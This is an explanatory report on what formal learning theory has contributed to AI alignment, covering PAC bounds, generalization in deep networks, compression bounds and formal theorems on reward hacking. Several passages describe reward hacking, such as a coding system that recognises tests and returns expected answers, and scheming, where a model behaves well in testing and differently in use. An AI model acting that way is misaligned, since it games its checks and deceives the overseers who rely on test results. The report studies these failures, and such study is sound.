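# What formal learning theory has and has not contributed to AI alignment

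## What learning theory proves and what alignment needs

Formal learning theory is the mathematical study of which rules a learner can find from data, and how many examples and how much computation it needs to find them. AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend. The two fields developed separately. Learning theory took its present form in the 1970s and 1980s, in statistics and theoretical computer science, and its central results concern simple tasks such as sorting objects into two classes. Alignment research is younger and now deals mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Learning theory is relevant to alignment because any system that learns from a limited number of examples has to act on cases it was not shown.

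### Learning from examples

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced the field's standard model, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives an example in which a man counts as "medium build" if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and stands between 5'4" and 6'0". On a chart of weight against height, this rule is a rectangle. The learner isn't given the rectangle, only the weights and heights of men drawn at random from some population, each with the correct label. From these it outputs a rule, whose error is the probability that it mislabels another man drawn at random from the same population. A PAC learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a rule whose error is at most ε, whatever the population and whichever rectangle is the true one. The learner needs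 the allowance δ because a random sample may be unrepresentative, and the allowance ε because rare cases may never appear in the sample.

A simple method is to take the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. Blumer and colleagues proved that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough, or about 2,400 for an error of 1% at 99% confidence.

A more general theorem covers any finite hypothesis class, the set H of rules that a learner can choose from. If the true rule is in H and the learner picks any rule that fits all m training examples, the PAC guarantee holds once

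m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where |H| is the number of rules. The proof is short. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no larger than δ, and solving for m, gives the bound.

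For a class of 2^1000 rules, one for every string of 1,000 bits, with ε = δ = 0.01, ln|H| is about 693 and ln(1/δ) about 4.6, so the bound comes to about 70,000 examples. That is a small sample for a class with far more members than there are atoms in the observable universe, and it is small because the bound depends on the logarithm of the class's size. As Servedio (2025) points out in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, the number of examples grows only in proportion to the length of the description that singles out a rule. Lowering δ to one in a million adds fewer than 1,000 examples, while halving ε doubles the sample. For modern neural networks, which have enormous numbers of parameters, classical bounds of this kind are usually vacuous, meaning true but uninformative.

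The theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that some rule in H is exactly right. In their widely used textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) consider this too strong for many practical tasks. Their "agnostic" version requires only that the learner's error come within ε of the error of the best rule in H. For the same 2^1000 rules, their bound rises from 70,000 examples to about 14 million, because it depends on 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The guarantee is also weaker, since a successful learner may err 31% of the time if the best rule in H errs 30% of the time.

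Counting rules does not work for infinite classes such as the rectangles, so learning theory uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead. A class "shatters" a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points yes or no, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2 because they can pick out any subset of a pair of points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. The medium-build rectangles have VC dimension 4. Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is PAC learnable, computation aside, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The number of parameters is an unreliable substitute for VC dimension, since Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class of sine waves with one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

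The class of all possible rules shatters every set of points, so no learner can learn it on an infinite domain. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to any algorithm that learns yes-or-no labels from a training set smaller than half the number of possible cases. For any such algorithm and training set size, there is a task that some rule solves perfectly but on which the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of ending with an error of 1/8 or more. If every rule is possible, the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the rest. A learner that generalizes must therefore prefer some rules to others that fit the data equally well. This preference, called its inductive bias, helps only when it suits the task.

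In online learning, unlike PAC learning, training continues during use. In each round the learner makes a choice, finds out the loss that every available choice would have produced, and adjusts. The cases need not be random, and an opponent may even pick them. Since an opponent can make any learner do badly in absolute terms, theorists measure regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed strategy in a comparison set. The Weighted Majority algorithm gives each of d strategies a weight, shrinks the weights of those that do badly, and picks a strategy at random in proportion to the weights. If the loss in each round is at most 1, its expected regret over T rounds is at most √(2T ln d). With 1,000 strategies and a million rounds, that is about 3,700, or less than 0.4% of the maximum loss per round.

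### The cost of computation

These results concern the number of examples a learner needs, not its running time. Valiant's definition also requires the learner to finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For the class of 2^1000 rules, 70,000 examples are enough in principle, but no computer could try the rules one by one. Some classes can be learned efficiently without trying every rule. For others there is strong evidence that no efficient method exists, and Valiant took his evidence from cryptography. A good cipher is easy to compute with the key, but an eavesdropper without the key cannot work out how to imitate it, even after seeing the encrypted forms of many messages they chose. Such a cipher is a simple function that no efficient learner can learn. More generally, Servedio explains that a moderate number of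 examples is enough to learn any logical circuit of moderate size, but that no efficient algorithm can do it under standard cryptographic assumptions. These assumptions are needed because nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard.

Checking can be as hard as learning. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the example of deciding whether any input makes a given neural network output 1. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Complexity theory also has more hopeful results, in which a weak checker verifies the claims of a much stronger party by questioning it. These results inspired proposals to supervise AI systems through debate.

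### What alignment researchers want

In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute describes the aim of alignment as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. In practice this means a system should pursue the intended goal, keep doing so in situations unlike its training, and be reliable where a single failure could do serious harm.

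Developers usually train a system on a proxy reward, a score they can measure, such as human ratings or the number of tests that a program passes. One kind of failure, reward hacking, is raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal or that harm it. A coding system does this if it writes a program that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. Another kind of failure, scheming, is behaving well in training or testing in order to pursue other goals later.

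Three gaps separate these concerns from the theorems. The first is between the training distribution, from which the training examples are drawn, and new situations. PAC guarantees hold only for new cases from the same distribution. Servedio gives the example of an animal that learns in the savannah which plants are good to eat and then finds itself in a rain forest. Aaronson regards alignment as a problem of exactly this kind. Any model that a reputable company releases will have behaved well in testing, so the concern is how it behaves on inputs unlike the tests. In the extreme case, scheming, a model that can tell a test from real use may make no errors in testing and do anything at all afterwards, without violating the PAC bound. Regret bounds need no fixed distribution, but the learner has to find out after each round how much loss its choices caused, and some mistakes would prevent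 any further rounds.

Another gap is that these guarantees cover the average case but not the worst case. With ε = 0.01, a system that handles a million requests may get 10,000 of them wrong, and the theorem doesn't determine which ones. The errors may be trivial, or they may be the ones an attacker is looking for. Reducing ε requires many more examples. For the class of 2^1000 rules, an error rate of one in a million takes about 700 million. Regret is a sum, so it can also be low despite a rare disaster among many good rounds. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Learning Theory* treats this as an open problem. Some proposed training methods come with a proof that the system will be honest in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, and the institute wants ways to restrict what the system can do in the rest.

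The last gap is that learning theorists take the loss, the measure of error, as given, while the goal in alignment is unknown. In the medium-build example every label is correct by definition, but human ratings of an AI system's answers can be wrong, because raters miss errors and reward what pleases them. A learner that predicts such ratings perfectly meets the PAC standard even though it has learned the raters' mistakes. More data of the same kind only improves predictions of the ratings, which are a proxy for the goal. Aaronson sees the same obstacle in the theorems on verification, which presuppose a formal statement of the claim to be verified. Someone would first have to formalize the claim that an AI will be nice and do what he wants, and he asks, "Isn't that, like, 90% of the problem?"

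Some theorists are now trying to include the unknown goal in the formal model. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes "Aligned-PAC" learning, which replaces the single loss with a family of proxies. Each proxy has its own loss function, distribution of examples and threshold for acceptable performance. The question is how many proxies a learner must see to do well on the rest of the family. This is a sensible way to pose the problem, but any guarantee depends on how well the family represents the intended goal. As the paper acknowledges, somebody still has to specify meaningful requirements.

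### How theory entered alignment research

Early alignment researchers, many of them around the Singularity Institute (later MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), reasoned from first principles about machines far more intelligent than people. In a 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Aaronson, an outsider to that work, argued that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, because researchers need an external check to tell when they are wrong. He thought alignment had gone for decades without either. Language models then supplied the data, and he told Filan that "AI safety is now an empirical subject".

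Theorists from neighbouring fields arrived at about the same time. OpenAI recruited Aaronson, a specialist in quantum computing, in 2022. Its alignment team hoped to use famous theorems about proof and verification to work out how a weak but trustworthy judge could get the truth out of a powerful AI. His best-known result from that period is instead a scheme for watermarking AI-written text. A language model picks each word partly at random. Aaronson's scheme replaces some of that randomness with the output of a function that uses a secret key. Anyone who has the key can later recognize the text, and its quality stays the same. OpenAI never deployed the scheme, but Google DeepMind uses a very similar one in its Gemini models.

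In a 2025 talk to a workshop of the UK institute, Aaronson, who runs a group for applying theory to alignment, judged the field's recent progress to have been "almost entirely empirical". Researchers had learned, mostly by trial and error, how to train models on human feedback, get round their safeguards and elicit scheming in experiments. He fears that methods supported only by experiments will fail against a far more capable system, which is when they matter most. But he had found no systematic answer to what theorists should do about it, only separate problems on which theory had helped or plausibly could.

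*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, groups the foundational work on alignment around limits on robustness, impossibility theorems and whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives a result in the classical style about using data on people's preferences to improve an existing model when the reward behind those preferences is unknown. A class of possible rewards is learnable in this sense if and only if its "alignment dimension", a counterpart of the VC dimension, is finite. The paper presents itself as an initial step, and how many examples the best method needs is still open.

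The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund, in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and chose 60 projects for its first grants, in fields including learning theory, mathematics, economics and cognitive science. New partners, including OpenAI, brought the total to £27 million. The institute at first announced a second round for the summer, but later wrote on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026 and pointed to other academic grants. This funding suggests that funders expect theory to be useful, but it isn't evidence that theory has already helped.

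### Four grades of contribution

A theoretical result can contribute to alignment in several ways, which this report sorts into four grades. A result *anticipated* a phenomenon if someone stated the result before people had seen the phenomenon in trained systems. It *explained* the phenomenon *afterwards* if the observation came first. Such explanations vary widely in value. The UK AI Security Institute complains that most current accounts of how language models fail outside their training distribution are "post-hoc stories", with no quantitative theory that could have predicted the failure.

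A result *changed practice* if developers train, test or deploy systems differently because of it, as Google DeepMind does with watermarking. Finally, a result may *show that something cannot be done*. The no-free-lunch theorem does this, and so does Valiant's argument from ciphers, provided that secure ciphers exist. An impossibility proof can save researchers years of work on a hopeless method, but it holds only under its own assumptions, and dropping one of them may make the problem solvable. In online learning, for example, Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that an opponent can inflict heavy regret on any learner whose predictions it can foresee, even when the comparison set holds only two strategies. Weighted Majority avoids this result because it chooses at random, and the opponent must commit before seeing the choice.

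## Generalization bounds and the case that theory is irrelevant to deep learning

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a system can do on new cases than on its training examples. These bounds are learning theory's main results, but the classical ones are far too loose to be useful for neural networks. Many researchers have concluded that theory has little to offer deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and some extend this conclusion to AI safety.

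### Why the classical bounds fail

A neural network computes its answers from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights slightly in a direction that reduces the error on the training examples. Each setting of the weights defines one rule for turning inputs into answers, and the network's hypothesis class is the set of all such rules.

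If the learner's rule may make some mistakes on the training examples, the theorem for finite classes takes the following form. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The last term is a penalty for having many rules to choose from. One of the networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) has 1,649,402 parameters and was trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. At 32 bits per parameter, ln|H| is about 37 million. Dividing by 2m = 100,000 and taking the square root gives about 19, and the δ term makes no visible difference. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the penalty to 1 would take about 18 million images, and reducing it to 0.1 would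 take 1.8 billion. The network labelled up to 89% of new images correctly after training on only 50,000.

This count of rules may be too high, because gradient descent may reach only a small part of the class. A bound that counted only the reachable rules might be informative. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by replacing the label of every training image with a random one, then training the same networks with the same settings. Random labels have no connection to the images, so the networks could learn nothing that would help with new images. The researchers expected training to stall or slow down substantially, but the networks memorized the labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer.

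| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain three-layer network | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain three-layer network | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted the labels of images made of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

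These results rule out any explanation that ignores the data. A bound that depends only on the network's design, the training method and the number of examples has the same value for true labels as for random ones. With random labels, the small Inception network made no errors on the training images and erred on about 90% of new ones, so a valid bound must allow a gap of about 90 percentage points between training and test error. It must allow the same gap for true labels, where the actual gap was 14 points. Bounds of this kind include those based on VC dimension, on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, and on uniform stability, which measures how much a training method's results can change when one example changes.

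Another standard explanation of generalization was regularization, a family of techniques that steer training towards simpler rules. Theory suggested that models with more parameters than examples need it. Yet when Zhang and colleagues turned off two of these techniques, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, the Inception network's test accuracy fell only from 89% to 86%. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For 50,000 images with 3,072 colour values each, that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as Inception has.

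None of this contradicts a theorem. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that the classical theory offers a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution, and that a large class may do well on a particular distribution without such a guarantee. Neyshabur and colleagues had already made related observations in 2015, and Belkin and colleagues later found similar behaviour in kernel machines, which are older and simpler than deep networks. The standard explanation of successful learning was that the learner either has a small class or gives up some accuracy on the training data for simplicity, and that explanation failed.

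### Bounds that grow as error falls

Theorists responded with bounds that depend on the trained network itself. For example, a network trained on true labels might stay closer to its random starting point than one that has memorized noise, and a bound could take this into account. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether such bounds shrink as training data increases, as test error does. They trained five-layer networks on varying numbers of examples, m, from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), while two leading bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts the error to about 37% and makes the bounds nearly five times larger. The bounds grow despite having √m in the denominator because the numerator contains measures of the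 weights' size that grow faster. These results are for networks whose weights were updated after every example. With larger batches, the bounds scaled better with m.

Nagarajan and Kolter attributed the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all these bounds. A uniform convergence bound guarantees that training error and true error are close for every rule in a class at once, so it covers whichever rule the learner picks. Their counterexample is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and outputs +1 or −1 depending on the total's sign.

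Each example has a few signal inputs, which point one way if the label is +1 and the opposite way if it is −1, and D noise inputs, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, where D is much larger than the number of examples m. The weights start at zero, and training is a single gradient step that multiplies each training example by its label and adds up the results. The signals add together in the weights because multiplying by the label makes them all point the same way. The weights on the noise inputs become a sum of the noise from all m examples, each multiplied by its label.

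With the paper's choice of scale, the signal contributes 4 towards the correct answer on every example. The noise in a new example is unrelated to the noise stored in the weights, so it contributes little. If D is 10,000 times m, it typically adds or subtracts about 0.3, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training example, the noise matches its own copy in the weights and contributes about 32 towards the correct answer, for a total of about 36.

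If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and leave the signals and labels unchanged, the signal still contributes 4, but the noise contributes −32. The total is −28, so the classifier gets every example in the reversed set wrong. Yet this set is just as likely to be drawn as the original, because the bell curve is symmetric about zero.

Any uniform convergence bound must be close to 1 in this case. The bound may exclude a fraction δ of possible samples as unlucky, but the excluded samples must be the same for every rule, and every sample has its own reversed partner. If δ is small, some sample and its partner both remain. The rule learned from that sample has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on the partner, and the bound must cover that gap. This holds even if the class contains only rules that the training method produces, all with tiny true error.

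The same effect appeared in an experiment with a two-layer network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew to about 65,000 points. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, and the network misclassified all of the moved points. They conjecture that gradient descent finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but irregular close to the training points. These irregularities hardly affect average error, but they matter for alignment because a system with a very low test error can still fail on tens of thousands of inputs that anyone with the training data could construct.

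Better proofs of the same kind would not have been enough. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on estimates of a rule's true error that use only the training set, the learned rule and the hypothesis class. If the class has VC dimension d and the training set has at most d/2 examples, every such estimate is off by about 1/8 or more for many combinations of training method and task. To see why, suppose there are d equally likely cases and the training set contains half of them. A rule that fits this half may be the true rule, with an error of zero, or it may be no better than guessing on the other half, with an error of about 1/4. The training set and the rule can be the same in both situations, so any estimate must be off by at least about 1/8 in one of them.

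Bounds that also account for the training method face a trade-off. If a method learns certain rich families of tasks well, no bound for it is tight on every distribution. Gastpar and colleagues therefore recommend studying specific combinations of method and data. Their theorem also helps explain why Jiang and colleagues, in an earlier experiment on more than a dozen published bounds, found none that was tight throughout.

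### The charge of irrelevance

These failures support a broader argument that theory is irrelevant to deep learning. *Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response to a recent defence of theory, describes pessimism among people who build AI systems, academic researchers in general, and all but three or four groups in the independent AI safety community. The critics' argument has four premises.

One premise is that progress in machine learning has come from measurement and trial and error. Researchers agree on a score, such as accuracy on ImageNet, then try many ideas and keep those that raise it. The critics' main example is computer vision. For decades, able researchers treated it as applied mathematics, much of it geometry, and did not solve it. Neural networks trained on large collections of images then outperformed their methods.

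Critics also object that learning theory makes the wrong assumptions and takes the wrong limits. They argue that it measures the complexity of a whole class of rules, when what matters is the structure of particular rules within it. Theorists often simplify by studying infinitely wide networks. In the best-known such limit, the "neural tangent kernel", a network's internal features hardly change during training, whereas much of the success of real networks comes from the features they learn. Some of these critics see more promise in singular learning theory, which studies how many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour.

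Critics also argue that theory explains deep learning's successes only after the fact, if at all. Even in hindsight, researchers struggle to explain why some successful techniques work, such as residual connections, which let signals skip layers. New explanations of generalization appear every year, but none has settled the question. Finally, critics cite the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter as proof that theory failed when experiments tested it. They conclude that safety researchers should expect no more help from theory than engineers have had.

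The historical premise is largely right about AI capabilities, and defenders of theory mostly concede it. The objection about infinite-width limits is right about the neural tangent kernel, but in some other limits the features do change during training. The experimental failures are real but concern particular families of bounds.

Even if theory has not improved models, it does not follow that theory cannot help make them safe. An engineer who wants a higher score can tell from the score whether a change worked and does not need to know why. The most worrying safety failures, however, may be ones that no existing test measures. Defenders of theory argue that explaining how a technique works could reveal such risks even if it never raised a score. They add that theorists have worked out some attacks on image classifiers before anyone tried them on real systems, and that developers might accept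 a less capable system in exchange for better assurance.

The critics grant that a usable theory would give stronger assurance than trial and error. But they argue that a safety theorem would have to describe the same networks that theory has so far failed to describe, so theory's poor record counts against its use for safety too. This inference is fair, but it only lowers the odds of success. Anyone who doubts that trial and error can make very capable systems safe still has a reason to work on theory.

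### Bounds based on compression

Some theorists answer the critics with bounds that are not vacuous. The bound of 19 treats all settings of the weights alike. An older approach gives each rule h a prior weight P(h), fixed before anyone sees the data, so that the weights of all the rules add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

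If all rules have equal weight, this is the earlier bound. If rules with shorter descriptions have more weight, the penalty depends on the length of the learned rule's description instead of the size of the class. A rule that compresses to C bits incurs a penalty of roughly √(C ln 2 / 2m), where m is the number of training examples. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a 6.6-megabyte network would have to compress to about 4.5 kilobytes for a penalty of 0.5, and to 180 bytes for a penalty of 0.1.

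PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the late 1990s, apply the same idea to a probability distribution over rules. The penalty depends on how far this distribution is from the prior, as measured by KL divergence. It can be smaller than the penalty for a single rule when many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, because the description doesn't have to specify one of them exactly.

Bounds of this type can distinguish learning from memorization, as the random-label experiment requires. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites 2017 work by Dziugaite and Roy, whose PAC-Bayes bounds were informative for networks trained on real MNIST data and vacuous for networks trained on noisy data. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used standard compression tools to extend the approach to networks of practical size, but its bounds were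 still "far from tight". A sharp bound for a network with 70% test accuracy would have required compressing it to about 30 kilobytes, roughly a tenth of the size the researchers achieved. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) improved the compression, and Wilson reports a resulting error bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence.

Researchers then turned to language models, which learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative bounds, for models of up to about 800 million parameters. But Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues note in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) that the compressed models in that work wrote ungrammatical text. They count each token as a data point, whereas the earlier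 bounds counted each document, so their sample is far larger. The tokens in a document are not independent, so their proof uses an inequality that lets each data point depend on those before it.

Lotfi and colleagues applied their bound to Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with each weight reduced to two bits. They proved that the 7-billion-parameter model's top guess for the next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time. The limit for the 70-billion-parameter model is 58.3%, while random guessing is wrong 99.99% of the time. The larger model has the weaker guarantee, even though it fits the text better, because the bound adds a penalty for the total number of bits in the weights. With 1.2 trillion tokens of data, that penalty is about 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger.

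This guarantee covers new continuations of contexts that appear in the data, but not new contexts. It isn't trivial, since most contexts have many plausible continuations, but users constantly give models contexts that are not in the data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives bounds that tighten as models grow, if developers increase the training data along with model size. The ratio of parameters to tokens then stays roughly constant, while the loss varies less from token to token and compression reduces accuracy less.

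Even a tight bound may fail to explain why a network generalizes. *Position* (2025) argues that if the compressed network makes many errors on the training data, a bound on it may measure the quality of the compression scheme and reveal little about the original network. It also found that the KL divergence in one such bound stayed almost flat as the training set grew, although a good measure of complexity should reflect how the amount of data changes the problem. Similarly, in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with a good bound, but no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier. They show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds on the original also fail.

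### Whether older theory already explains the puzzle

Wilson goes further and concludes from the compression bounds that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization. He argues that a learner can generalize even with an arbitrarily large hypothesis class, provided it prefers simpler rules among those that fit the data, a preference he calls a soft inductive bias. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a heavier penalty on higher powers. Given points on a straight line, it fits something close to a straight line. It uses the higher powers only when the lower ones can't fit the data well, yet it can also fit pure noise. The polynomial therefore behaves much like the networks in the random-label experiment, although it is not a neural network.

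Wilson makes a similar case about "double descent", in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. The phenomenon appeared in the literature by 1989 and also occurs in linear models, though many regard it as a mystery of deep learning. Wilson also doubts that gradient descent is the main reason networks generalize. Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they found some that fitted the data, and these networks generalized about as well as networks trained with gradient descent. This suggests that most weights that fit the data also generalize well.

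The classical theorems connect generalization with small classes of rules, whereas the newer explanations rely on the simplicity of individual rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity with generalization. They add that a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, because a rule that is short in one encoding may be long in another.

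The proof of the compression bound supports their point, even though the bound looks like the missing theorem. The proof uses only one fact about the description language, that it has at most 2^C descriptions of C bits, so a language that gave short descriptions to extremely complicated rules would produce an equally valid bound. The bound can certify a network that compresses well in a language chosen beforehand, but it does not explain why training on photographs or text produces such networks. Wilson himself considers it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

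The general framework predates modern deep learning, as Wilson stresses, but theorists computed most of the informative bounds after engineers had shown that large networks generalize. Compression bounds therefore gave only a partial explanation, after the fact.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) defend theory differently in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They accept that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning" and that the classical frameworks cannot explain how well networks learn. They think the field should become more like physics. Their proposed theory, "learning mechanics", would describe how training changes a network and make numerical predictions that experiments could refute. It would aim for accurate predictions of average behaviour instead of classical theory's worst-case guarantees.

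They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- simplified networks whose training theorists can solve exactly
- limits, such as infinite width, that make real networks easier to analyse
- simple empirical laws, such as the regular fall in error as models and data grow
- methods for separating the effects of training settings from the rest of the process
- patterns that recur across different networks and tasks

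The clearest practical success is a method for choosing the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each step of training. Normally the best learning rate changes with the size of the network, and searching for it on a very large model is expensive. By studying networks whose width grows without limit, Greg Yang and his collaborators worked out how the initial weights and the learning rates of different layers must change with width so that every layer keeps learning at a useful pace. With this scaling, known as μP, developers can find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a much larger one. So far, this theory has changed practice mainly by making training cheaper.

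The result also partly changed a critic's mind. Within days of writing the sceptical review of Simon and colleagues' paper, the reviewer returned to the research behind the result. The reviewer had remembered it as one person's isolated achievement, but now found that it built on several years of work by others on how signals travel through very wide networks. The reviewer decided that this work deserved more credit, because it had made cumulative progress and its predictions had been confirmed. The reviewer did not withdraw the rest of the criticism. To the reviewer, the experiments of 2016 and 2019 still looked damning for the older bounds, and a theory of why networks generalize, or of which features they learn, still looked far off.

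Simon and colleagues also argue that their programme would help with safety. Governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and a theory could identify the quantities that matter. It could also provide a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. But learning mechanics mainly describes coarse averages, so, like a PAC guarantee, it may give no warning of rare, disastrous failures.

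### Test error and goals

Developers rarely need a generalization bound to be assured about test error. They can keep some examples out of training and count the network's mistakes on them. With 10,000 such examples, the measured error rate is within about 1.6 percentage points of the true one with 99% confidence, however large the network is. This guarantee also comes from learning theory, but it requires no theory of neural networks. It is also much tighter than the compression bounds, so their main value must be in what they explain.

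Neither a held-out test nor a generalization bound reveals a model's goals. Suppose two assistants give the same answers in every kind of conversation that occurs in training, but one aims to help its users and the other aims for high ratings. Their error on the training distribution is the same, so no statement about that error can distinguish them. The bounds for language models are even less informative about goals, because they concern the prediction of text. Lotfi and colleagues found weaker guarantees for the versions of LLaMA 2 that Meta had trained further for dialogue. That training made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, which has little bearing on whether it made them better assistants.

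An explanation of generalization could still matter for alignment because, when several goals fit the training data equally well, the learner's inductive bias (its tendency to favour some rules over others) determines which one it acquires. A general preference for compressible rules does not guarantee that the learner acquires the intended goal, since "obtain high ratings" may have a shorter description than "help the user". A theory useful for alignment would have to predict which of the two a given training process will produce. Compression bounds are not designed to do this, and learning mechanics cannot yet do it.

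## Reward hacking and the theory of optimizing an imperfect measure

People knew about reward hacking long before anyone proved theorems about it in machine learning. The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Later writers gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) lists some early cases. In 2001 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that colleges were rejecting their best applicants to look more selective. In 2002 researchers described an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. In 2016 a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonuses and ignored the course. In 2017 a robot meant to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, which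 fooled its reward model.

One important theorem did come first, but in economics. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that workers with several tasks shift effort from the tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. In machine learning, Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in 2022, years after the boat example.

### A theorem against almost every proxy

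Their definition compares policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its value J is the total reward it earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the outcome worse.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to its owner, and the proxy gives one point for each room cleaned. Cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen (two points against one), but the owner prefers the clean kitchen (3 against 2.5). If the kitchen is worth only 2, the proxy never reverses the owner's preference, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one.

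That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the attic, and also cleans the bedroom one time in ten, averages more points than one that cleans only the kitchen (1.1 versus 1) but delivers less value (1.15 versus 2).

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives all policies the same value. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. If the policies include every small variation on some starting policy, these frequencies can change in any direction the system allows. When neither reward is trivial and the two rank policies differently, some small change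 therefore raises one value and lowers the other. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this second theorem needs an extra condition to exclude a degenerate case. It also extended the first theorem to systems that plan with an imperfect model of their surroundings. On large sets of policies, except in trivial cases, any such model whose ranking of policies differs from the true one will reverse the true order of some pair. For finite lists, the paper found no general guarantee that a safe model exists.

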